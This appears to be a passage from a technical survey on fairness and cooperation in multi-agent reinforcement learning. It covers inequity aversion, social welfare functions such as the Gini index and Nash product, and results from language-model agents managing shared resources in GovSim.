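Agents cooperate in Cleanup by working and in Harvest by showing restraint. In Cleanup, an agent with guilt soon learns by trial and error that cleaning makes apples grow for the others, which closes the gap between its harvest and theirs. Fining an agent that isn't cleaning may make it try something else, but doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

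In Harvest, guilt over being ahead is a poor signal of when an agent should hold back. Whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends largely on where the apples are, and it may be ahead while harvesting a patch dense enough to recover easily. A fine is a clearer signal if it reaches the agent just as it is stripping a patch.

What the agents learn first also matters. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt has an effect only if early learning produces several cooperators, as in the lake calculation above. They believe this happens in Cleanup, while agents in Harvest first learn to eat everything. Policing, by contrast, needs defectors to punish.

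Guilt and envy help only if their penalties come quickly. The shortage that follows overharvesting comes too late for an agent to learn much from it, but guilt, or a fine from an envious neighbour, arrives within a few steps. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the guilt penalties in Cleanup and the envy penalties in Harvest, and the benefits disappeared. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore doesn't need to foresee the orchard's collapse, as long as the behaviour that causes it also makes rewards unequal right away.

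### What happened when others tried it again

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tests these agents again with a more recent learning algorithm. The next table gives the results for Cleanup with five agents, averaged over eight training runs.

| Type of agent | Total harvest | Harvest of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, as in 2018 | 964 | 96 |
| Rewarded for the others' gains as well as its own | 1,530 | 0 |
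| Inequity-averse with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Inequity-averse agents harvested nearly four times as much as selfish agents. Agents that valued the others' gains harvested even more, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them ate nothing.

In Cleanup, the 2018 version overstates inequality. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although its work will soon bring it apples, so any agent that is eating seems unfairly ahead. With a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating altogether. The look-ahead version adds an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn from its current position, which removes most of this false gap. It roughly doubled the harvest compared with the same agents without look-ahead. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the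 40% they would do under an equal split.

The improvement depends on seeing the whole map. When agents saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, those with look-ahead harvested nothing, because they misjudged the prospects of agents in places they couldn't see. Giving look-ahead to the 2018 version cut its harvest from 573 apples to none. The 2018 version also did worse in larger groups, harvesting 820 apples with three agents but only 345 with seven, about the same as seven selfish agents (313).

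The new Harvest results contradict the old ones. Agents of the 2018 type, in a group of seven, had the total return of −1,935 cited earlier as an example of destructive fighting. That average has a margin of error of ±4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. But the agents did badly in the other runs too, and often almost stopped harvesting. Envy may therefore protect an orchard, as it did in 2018, or lead to destructive fighting, and the outcome seems to depend on details such as the map, the group size and the weights.

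### Aiming for a ratio

Social value orientation is a related idea from psychology that describes how a person weighs their own outcome against the outcomes of others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{reward of agent } i}\right)$$

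The angle is 45° if the agent gets as much as the others do on average, and about 72° if the others average three times as much as the agent. Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty for any deviation from it. An agent with a target of 0° avoids the penalty only if it gets everything, and one with a target of 90° avoids it only if the others get everything.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. Agents with a target of 45°, which amounts to a preference for equality, barely did better than selfish ones. Their total return was 666 in a version of Harvest, compared with 588 for selfish agents, and close to zero in Cleanup. Populations with a target of 90° reached 1,553 in Harvest and 564 in Cleanup, but a few agents got most of the rewards. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° did best, at 1,939.

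The 45° agents may have done poorly partly because the angle, like the Gini index, ignores the size of the harvest. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by testing only 90° populations.

### Combining fairness with altruism

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* addresses this problem with a utility that rises with the size of the returns as well as with their equality. For two agents, the Altruistic and Fairness Preference (AFP) is

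$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $a$ determines how selfish the agent is. With $\rho = 1$, the utility is a weighted average of the two returns. Lower values of $\rho$ give more weight to the smaller return. In Cleanup, the researchers used $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. If each agent has a return of 16, the utility is 16. If the other agent gets all 32 points, the utility is 5.4, and if the agent itself gets them all, the utility is 0.08.

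The agents of Hughes and colleagues compare their recent rewards, while an AFP agent learns from the returns that both agents collect after each action. An AFP agent that cleans therefore gets credit for the apples its work produces later.

The main experiments used pairs of agents. In Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time, to make the task harder. The equality scores in the table include the small-group correction, so 0 means one agent took everything.

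| Method | Cleanup: reward per step | Cleanup: equality | Harvest: reward per step | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

In Cleanup, AFP was more than twice as efficient as inequity aversion and more equal. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten AFP runs, but in only two of ten runs with inequity aversion. With a shared or a purely selfish reward, one agent always did all the cleaning. In Harvest, the selfish pair had the most equal returns but one of the smallest totals.

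The Harvest comparison used a single random seed and only two agents, which is an easy case because neither agent can hide among several free-riders. The paper appeared in 2026 but has the header of a 2022 conference, so it doesn't compare AFP with more recent methods.

Further tests separated the two parts of the preference, altruism (concern for others' returns) and fairness (dislike of inequality). In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made equality collapse. More fairness made both the returns and the work more equal without noticeably changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, fairness made little difference except at an extreme setting. In these tests, altruism produced the cooperation, and fairness mainly determined how the agents divided the work and the returns.

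### When the agents are unequal to begin with

All these methods treat a gap in rewards as a sign that some agent is behaving unfairly. But if one agent earns more per apple than another, the gap remains even when both cooperate fully. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

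| First prisoner, second prisoner | Payoffs | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If both prisoners cooperate, the second serves five years more than the first. Betraying the first narrows the gap to two years, so an envy penalty makes betrayal more attractive to the second. The second still serves the longer sentence after the betrayal, so the betrayer looks like the victim if we compare only raw payoffs.

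The paper proposes three changes, which work with both inequity aversion and social value orientation. The first is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range so far:

$$\text{rescaled reward} = \frac{\text{current value} - \text{lowest value so far}}{\text{highest value so far} - \text{lowest value so far}}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, rescaling makes the players' rewards equal when both cooperate, and makes the betrayer's reward higher when only one does. The second change multiplies the penalties by a weight for each agent, so that agents with more influence on the game have stronger social preferences. The paper compares this to progressive taxation. The third change removes the need to see everyone's rewards. Each agent observes only the neighbours in its view, who pass on their latest estimates for agents farther away.

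The researchers tested the combined method in Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners had such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With ordinary social value orientation and a target of 45°, the low earners aimed their time-out beams at the high earners. The combined method ended this targeting, and both returns and sustainability rose.

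In a second version, all the agents earned the same per apple but half had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion made the group more cooperative than selfish learning did, but widened the gap between the two types. The new method nearly closed that gap and reduced the firing. Agents using the new method also learned faster to leave each other's coins alone in Coins, a two-agent game in which taking a coin of the other's colour hurts the other agent. All these tests compare the old methods with the three changes together, so they don't show how much each change contributes. The researchers also had to set the agents' weights by hand.

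These results support the objection that equal returns are the wrong target for unequal agents. If all ten agents in the first Harvest test ate the same number of apples, their returns would still have a Gini index of 0.25. Equalising their returns would also lower the group's total, as it did for the two unequal earners in the previous section.

Rescaling each agent's smoothed reward by its own past range can hide unfair treatment, because that treatment may have limited the range. Suppose other agents keep one agent out of the orchard, and its smoothed reward has never risen above 2. When its smoothed reward is 2, its rescaled score is 1, the highest possible. An agent inside the orchard whose smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 9 and is now 6 scores only 0.67. The rescaled comparison puts the excluded agent ahead, so the agent in the orchard incurs no guilt penalty for earning more.

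Equal apple counts may also be the wrong target. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested Cleanup with two agents that got 2 points per apple and three that got 1. With every method, including those given the true rewards, both types ate about the same number of apples, so the 2-point agents ended with about twice the return. This gap seems fair if the points represent skill at selling apples, but if they represent how badly an agent needs food, the 2-point agents arguably should have had more apples.

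Rescaling therefore works better for detecting who is cooperating than for judging who is badly off. An agent can use rescaled rewards to avoid punishing a productive neighbour that cooperates, while researchers still check the poorest agent's actual harvest.

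## How can total harvest and equality be combined in one objective?

Inequity aversion changes each agent's own reward. A designer can instead train all the agents to raise a single score for the whole group, using a formula that economists call a social welfare function. The formula must specify how many apples a more equal division is worth.

### Three harvests under six rules

Suppose five agents can reach any of three outcomes. In A, they harvest 10 apples each. In B, one agent harvests 40 and the other four still harvest 10 each. In C, one agent harvests 60 and the other four harvest 5 each.

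| Rule | A: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | B: 40, 10, 10, 10, 10 | C: 60, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Lowest harvest (maximin) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Nash product (fifth root) | 10 | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Half efficiency, half $E$ | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Total × (1 − $G$) | 50 | 56 | 36 |
| $E$ alone | 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

B and C have the same total, although four of the five agents get twice as much in B. Maximin scores A and B the same, so 30 extra apples don't raise a group's score unless some of them reach the poorest agent.

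The **Nash product** multiplies all the agents' returns. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms that Xu and colleagues used in Cleanup. Doubling any agent's harvest doubles the product, so raising a poor agent from 5 apples to 10 counts as much as raising a rich one from 60 to 120. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for its mathematical properties.

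But the Nash product is 0 if any agent's return is 0, however much the others harvest. Negative returns make it misleading, since returns of −1 and −3 give a product of 3, while two returns of 1 give only 1. Each of the higher-scoring Cleanup groups that Jaques and colleagues trained on a shared reward had at least one agent without a positive return, so the Nash product would have been useless for comparing them.

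The Nash product also belongs to a family of rules with a parameter $\alpha$. The rule is the plain total at $\alpha = 0$ and the Nash product at $\alpha = 1$, and it approaches maximin as $\alpha$ grows. In the Harvest and Cleanup experiments of *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a higher $\alpha$ generally led to a lower $G$. One method was an exception at $\alpha = 1.5$, probably because its settings were hard to tune.

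A designer can also add efficiency and equality together with chosen weights. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) does this with a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between total utility and fairness. In the table, efficiency is the total divided by 80, the assumed maximum harvest. With equal weights, B scores higher than A, but A scores higher if the weight on efficiency is below 44%. The ranking can also depend on the assumed maximum. If the orchard could have yielded 200 apples, A scores higher even with equal weights, because B's 30 extra apples are a smaller share of the maximum.

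### The rank weights behind total × (1 − G)

In *Real National Income* (1976), the economist Sen proposed multiplying income by 1 − $G$ to compare incomes. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the same formula, written as the mean minus the mean times $G$, as a possible training objective. Jaques and colleagues applied the formula to harvests, but only to score groups after training.

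The formula looks like an arbitrary mixture of two scores, but it is a weighted sum of the harvests. Arrange the harvests in ascending order, from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(N)}$, and let $H$ be the total. The agent in place $k$ is the richer one in $k-1$ pairs and the poorer one in $N-k$. Its harvest therefore enters the sum of all differences $k-1$ times with a plus sign and $N-k$ times with a minus sign, so

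$$G = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(2k-N-1)\,x_{(k)}$$

$$H(1-G) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)+1}{N}\,x_{(k)}$$

For five agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 9/5, 7/5, 1, 3/5 and 1/5. B's score is 10 × 24/5 + 40 × 1/5 = 48 + 8 = 56.

All the weights are positive, so the score never falls when one agent gains and no one loses. An extra apple for the richest agent adds 1 to the total and subtracts 4/5 for the wider gaps to the other four agents, so the score rises by 1/5. If an agent overtakes another, its weight gets smaller but stays positive.

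This no longer holds strictly with the small-group correction. The weights for five agents become 2, 3/2, 1, 1/2 and 0, so the richest agent's gains add nothing to the objective, and A and B both score 50.

The weighted sum also works for negative returns, which can make $G$ undefined or push the equality score above 1. For two agents, the weights are 3/2 for the lower return and 1/2 for the higher. Returns of 1 and −1, for which $G$ is undefined, score −1. Returns of −1 and −3, which had an equality score of 1.25, score −5.

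Creedy (2021), in *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure*, describes another way to reach the same number, using a result Sen found in 1973. If we pick two agents at random, possibly the same one twice, and record the smaller harvest, the average over all such picks is the mean harvest times 1 − $G$. In B, 24 of the 25 picks give 10 apples and one gives 40, for an average of 11.2, and five times 11.2 is 56. The rule is thus a milder version of maximin, applied to pairs instead of the whole group.

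Jaques and colleagues discarded the Harvest runs with an idle agent and, as a second check, multiplied the totals by 1 − $G$. They found that agents rewarded for influencing one another still did better. But the multiplication only partly solves the problem of idle agents, which can still make a group look far more cooperative than it is. In the lake example with an idle fifth agent, the group harvested 576 tons with a $G$ of 0.2, so it scores 461. Five agents that all fished too much harvested 160 tons, so they can't score more than 160.

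### What the weights imply

With five agents, the poorest agent's weight is nine times that of the richest. Taking an apple from the richest agent leaves the score unchanged if a ninth of it reaches the poorest. Okun's leaky bucket, a metaphor for losses in redistribution, could therefore lose eight-ninths of the apple without lowering the score. In a transfer from the second-poorest agent to the poorest, it could lose only two-ninths.

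These rates depend on the agents' ranks, not their harvests. Creedy objects that the Gini index does not reflect the values of anyone who thinks the acceptable loss should depend on how rich and poor the two people are. He adds that reports of Gini values rarely mention this.

Sen (1973), in *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*, derived the rank weights from four axioms. The two most important are that a person in a worse position should have a higher weight, and that the weights may depend only on the order of the positions. Sen considered the second the most controversial. Under it, the difference between two people's weights changes when others move into the gap between them, even if neither gains or loses anything. Sen found the axioms "somewhat appealing" but was not prepared to fight for them.

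Fixed rates can also make the rule jump from one extreme to the other. In the earlier example, two agents share 100 apples, and one earns 2 points per apple while the other earns 1. The table shows the division each rule selects in this case and when the first agent earns 4 points per apple instead.

| Rule | Returns if the first agent earns 2 points per apple | Returns if it earns 4 points |
|---|---|---|
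| Total | 200 and 0 | 400 and 0 |
| Nash product | 100 and 50 | 200 and 50 |
| Total × (1 − $G$) | 67 and 67 | 400 and 0 |
| Maximin | 67 and 67 | 80 and 80 |

With two agents, total × (1 − $G$) gives a point for the poorer agent three times the weight of a point for the richer one. It is therefore highest at equal returns if the first agent is less than three times as productive as the second, and highest with everything going to the first agent if the ratio is above three. The Nash product is highest at 50 apples each in both cases.

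### The levelling-down objection

A is better than B if we judge by $G$ alone. A group could get from B to A by destroying 30 of the richest agent's apples, which would raise its equality score from 0.7 to 1 but help nobody. If equality is good in itself, then making the richest people worse off and nobody better off must be an improvement in at least one respect, and critics don't see what has improved. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

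Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of the things that matter. On this view, B is worse than A in one respect but better overall. Total × (1 − $G$) expresses that judgement numerically. Inequality lowers B's score from 80 to 56, which is still higher than A's 50.

Egalitarians who give this reply accept that levelling down achieves something good, so they also need to defend that claim. Suppose the four agents with 10 apples in B cleaned the river all day, and the fifth only ate. Many people would call the outcome unfair, although none of the cleaners would have more in A. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone. A critic can answer that the outcome is unfair because of how the fifth agent got its apples. $G$ doesn't measure that, and would be just as high if the agent had earned them.

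Some people avoid the dispute by caring about how little the poorest have rather than about the gaps between people. The sum of logarithms behind the Nash product fits this position. It favours poorer agents, but the value it gives to one agent's harvest does not depend on the other agents' harvests.

An objective that includes the total harvest can still favour levelling down if it penalises inequality heavily enough. The weighted sum of efficiency and $E$ does so when efficiency has a weight below 44%. The sum of inequity-averse agents' utilities can also do so. An extra apple for the richest agent changes that sum by $1-(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the weights for envy and guilt. With the earlier weights of 1 and 0.5, the sum falls by 0.5.

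### Other falling weights

The rank weights don't have to fall in equal steps. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced a broader family, and researchers now use it under the name generalised Gini function:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,x_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_N \ge 0$$

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this definition with weights that add up to 1. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other rules are special cases. Putting all the weight on the poorest agent gives maximin, and equal weights give the average harvest. If the weights are positive and strictly falling, the score rises with any agent's gain and with any transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one that keeps their order.

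The choice of weights matters most when one agent is far behind. In a fourth outcome, D, one agent gets nothing and the other four get 20 apples each. Its $G$ is 0.2, so its total × (1 − $G$) is 64, higher than B's 56, although every agent in B has at least 10 apples.

A designer who finds this unacceptable can use steeper weights. If each weight is half the one before (16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, divided by 31), the scores are 10 for A, 11.0 for B and 9.7 for D. The richest agent's gains still raise the score, but D now scores below both A and B because one of its agents has nothing.

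### How agents learn from a group score

Learning programs improve by small steps, so a training method has to turn the group's score into a signal for each step. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the direction of such a step from the chain rule:

$$\nabla W = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial W}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla J_i$$

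$J_i$ is the expected return of agent $i$, and $\nabla J_i$ is the change to the policies that would raise that return fastest. The fraction in front is how much the group's score rises when agent $i$ gains a point. For total × (1 − $G$), this fraction is the agent's rank weight, so the poorest of five agents has nine times as much influence on learning as the richest. Under maximin, the fraction is zero for every agent except the poorest.

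The method grew out of work on a single learner that serves several users. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained such a learner to maximise the generalised Gini function. They required a fair solution to waste nothing, treat identical users alike and favour transfers from better-off users to worse-off ones. Zimmer and colleagues then extended the approach to separate agents with a method called SOTO, in which one part of each agent learns from the agent's own reward and another learns from the group's score.

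A designer must also decide whether to average the returns before computing the score or compute a score for each episode and average those. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents gets 10 apples and which gets none. The expected returns are 5 and 5, so total × (1 − $G$) is 10 under the first method. But each episode scores only 5, so the average score under the second method is 5. A plan that always gives both agents 4 apples scores 8 either way, so it ranks below the coin toss under the first method and above it under the second.

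*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness requires the first method, which scores expected returns. As with the choice of time window, this is reasonable only if agents can wait for their luck to even out. Training with this method is also harder, because the score depends on whole returns and doesn't split into separate rewards for each step.

### Fair-PPO: a penalty on the gap between groups

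La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep each agent's ordinary objective and subtract a penalty for unfairness. Their method, Fair-PPO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. The penalty concerns two groups of agents that differ in some trait that shouldn't affect their rewards:

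$$\text{penalty} = a\,\left|\bar R_1-\bar R_0\right| + b\,\left|\bar V_1-\bar V_0\right|$$

$\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ are the groups' average returns in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average future returns that the agents' networks predict from the current situation. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 1, including both at 0, which is plain PPO.

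They tested the method in a version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue. Each colour grows better when more bushes have that colour, and agents can recolour bushes or ripen berries for others to eat. Half of the agents with each preference can move only every second turn, and the penalty compares these slow agents with the fast ones.

Many combinations narrowed the gap between slow and fast agents, but average rewards were generally lower when the gap was smaller. Agents spent much of their time ripening berries under the policies with the smallest gaps, and focused on eating under those with the largest. La Malfa and colleagues report that the Gini index of the whole population was no worse than with plain PPO, though they show this in a chart without giving the values.

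The penalty and $G$ measure different things. If two slow agents get 20 and 0 berries and two fast agents get 10 each, the group averages are equal and the penalty is zero, but $G$ is 0.375. The measures also diverged for FEN, an older method in which a controller switches each agent between selfish and fair behaviour. FEN had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents, yet much lower rewards and a much worse Gini index than the other methods. Its agents learned to eat until the berries ran out.

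A group can also reduce a penalty on absolute gaps by lowering everyone's returns. Halving every return halves the penalty but leaves $G$ unchanged.

In a second test, a simulated hospital, one version of Fair-PPO reduced the gap in rewards between patients with and without impaired mobility by 22% compared with plain PPO, from 6.83 to 5.31. But the number of patients treated per day fell by 35%, from 106 to 69. Much of that fall may reflect variation between runs, because plain PPO treated only 64 patients a day in another comparison in the same paper. SOTO had a larger gap in absolute terms, 9.10, but it also treated 240 patients a day, more than twice as many as either PPO method.

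### Who is behind, and by how much

Nguyen and colleagues also apply their criticism of inequality indices to training objectives such as the generalised Gini function. They argue that a single number does not separate who is treated unequally from how large the inequality is.

For example, the earlier group with a free-rider (18, 8, 8, 8 and 8 apples) and a group that harvests 5, 10, 10, 10 and 15 apples both have a $G$ of 0.16. With a tolerance band of 20% around the mean, only the free-rider is outside the band in the first group, by 6 apples. In the second group, two agents are outside it, by 3 apples each. Nguyen and colleagues record which agents are outside the band and by how much, so a designer can also check whether the same agent is outside in every episode.

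Their training method maximises the total harvest but sets a limit on their tolerance-band measure. If a group exceeds the limit, the penalty on agents outside the band increases every few episodes. If the group stays within the limit, the penalty fades and training goes back to maximising the total.

This penalty applies to agents far below the mean as well as those far above it. It may push an agent below the mean to harvest more, but it also penalises an agent that others have kept away from the apples. A very unequal pair like the earlier one, with harvests of 20 and 0, would stay within any limit.

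The researchers tested the method in two games. In one of them, four agents share a single server. If the agents used the server all the time and shared it equally, each would have a utility of about 0.25.

| Method | Share of time the server is in use | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQMIX (no fairness aim) | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SOTO with generalised Gini weights | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
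| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| FEN with the new limit | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| SOTO with the new limit | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

With SOTO, one agent had the server almost to itself, although the training objective was supposed to favour the poorest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such results to using a single welfare score. But on one such score, total × (1 − $G$), SOTO's result scores about 0.26 and WQMIX's about 0.30, while equal use of a busy server would score nearly 1. This suggests that the main problem was SOTO's failure to learn what its objective rewarded, not the objective itself. Alternatively, different agents may have held the server in different episodes, which an objective based on expected returns would not count as unequal.

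The new limit made the results less unequal without reducing server use for either FEN or SOTO. Still, the worst-off agent ended with at most a fifth of an equal share.

### Equality as information

A designer can also measure equality and show it to the learner without rewarding it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego had language models write programs for ten agents in Cleanup and revise them three times. In one condition, the model received only its previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. Both conditions instructed the model to maximise the average reward.

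| Information for the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro: efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro: equality | Claude Sonnet 4.6: efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.01 | −3.06 |
| Average reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 1.37 | 0.09 |

With the social measures as well as the reward, Gemini's efficiency was 54% higher and Sonnet's 20% higher, and both models' programs produced more equal harvests. Each figure is based on averages over three runs, and the ranges overlap. Gemini's efficiency ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures.

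Gallego explains the improvement by what he calls feedback aliasing. A Cleanup group can have too few cleaners, so that waste stops the apples from growing, or too many, so that cleaning loses more reward than it produces. Both mistakes can lead to the same average reward, but they need opposite corrections. According to Gallego, too few cleaners lead to low sustainability and too many to low equality, because the cleaners give up reward while others eat. The programs fit this explanation. Models given the social measures wrote schedules that adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of waste, while those given only the reward assigned fixed roles.

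In Gathering, where no agent has to clean, the extra measures made almost no difference to efficiency. Gemini scored 4.59 with them and 4.58 without, and Sonnet scored 3.53 with them and 3.47 without.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in Cleanup came from equality, because the model received either all four measures or none. Efficiency can't have contributed much, since it is the average reward multiplied by a constant. Equality is also an unreliable sign of too many cleaners, since the score is a perfect 1 if all ten agents clean equally and none eats.

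The published averages can't be safely combined because some equality scores are negative, a result of the points agents lose by cleaning. For Sonnet's first programs, multiplying average efficiency by average equality gives +3.1, the best result in the table, even though those programs lost points on average. In a single run, total × (1 − $G$) can't exceed the total, so the true average for these programs is at most −1.01 per step. Researchers have to compute the combined score for each run before averaging, as they must with $G$.

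## How do language-model agents share a common resource?

In Gallego's experiments, one program controlled every agent. Other researchers make each agent a separate copy of a language model, which reads a description of the situation and decides how much to take. They don't train these agents for the game. An agent's behaviour depends on what the model already knows, the wording of its instructions and what the other agents do.

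Groups of language-model agents often get high equality scores, partly because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to request the same amount, whether or not the resource can sustain it.

### Fifteen models in GovSim

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in GovSim, their twelve-month game in which agents harvest privately and discuss openly. Every model played each of the fishing, pasture and pollution versions five times. The table shows six of the models.

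| Model | Runs that lasted the whole year | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 of 15 | 16.7% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 16.7% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 26.2% | 0.91 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 48.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 52.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 55.0% | 0.94 |

Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Opus both have an equality score of 0.91, although Claude-3 Opus harvested almost three times as much. Llama-3-70B emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Its score is not evidence that its agents tried to share, since GovSim's random allocation alone gives about 0.90.

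Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor foresight. In a separate test, they asked each model to choose a harvest on its own. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this test also made the shared resource last longer.

The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable amount and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" On average, the reminder made the resource last four months longer and raised efficiency by 24 percentage points.

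### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested how a group copes with a free-rider. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined them. Its instructions were to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and it didn't know what had happened before it arrived.

Efficiency fell from 55.0% to 31.3%, and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Five of the 15 runs still lasted the whole year. The average over all runs was 6.6 months, so the other ten must have lasted just under four months on average. They typically collapsed around the time the newcomer arrived.

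The late start accounts for some of the inequality, because the newcomer missed the first three harvests. But even if it had harvested nothing and the other four had shared equally, the equality score would have been 0.80, so some agents must have taken far more than others that were also harvesting.

The group could sometimes get the newcomer to harvest less. In one run, the newcomer took a very large harvest in its first month, then cut back after discussions with the others. The experiment covered only GPT-4o, and because the newcomer was told to be selfish, the results don't show how often models free-ride without being told to.

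### Repeating the test

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. Each retested model had the same outcome as before, either sustaining the lake's fish or failing to. GPT-4-turbo reached 100% efficiency with perfect equality. GPT-4o also fished all year in every run, but its agents caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, so its low efficiency came partly from excessive caution.

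Among the models new to the test, GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example of agents harvesting equally but exhausting the resource. Its agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, with perfect equality and an efficiency of 16.7%. With the universalization reminder, they caught 120 tons each over the year, which raised efficiency to 100% while equality stayed perfect.

At the other extreme, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had an equality score of 0.32, not far above the minimum of 0.2 for five agents, so copies of a model don't always act alike.

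The wording of the task had a large effect. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game as a shared house where the agents must remove trash, but kept the arithmetic the same. Eight of eleven models got through the whole year in every run, compared with three of the eleven in the fishing version. Agents also discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with the fish. The researchers suggest that the models learned the custom of rotating household chores in training.

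Adding even a sentence about how the agents get along can change the outcome. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how favourably they regarded one another, how far they trusted one another or how open they were to one another's proposals. Groups with only positive relations generally did better than groups with only negative ones, on a score that mainly reflects survival and overuse. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, positive relations helped some models and harmed others. GovSim results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

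### Newer models at the lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on the lake with one change. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and must leave the game for good if its catch and savings together fall short. The full lake yields 50 tons a month, which is enough for the five agents, who need 35 in total. The table shows five-run averages for groups that could talk but not make binding rules.

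| Model | Months of fishing | Efficiency | Equality | Agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6 | 21.8% | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 | 92.2% | 0.97 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 10.0 | 60.5% | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.0 | 87.7% | 0.88 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 11.8 | 86.8% | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 8.4 | 55.5% | 0.95 | 4.0 |
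| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 58.8% | 0.79 | 1.6 |

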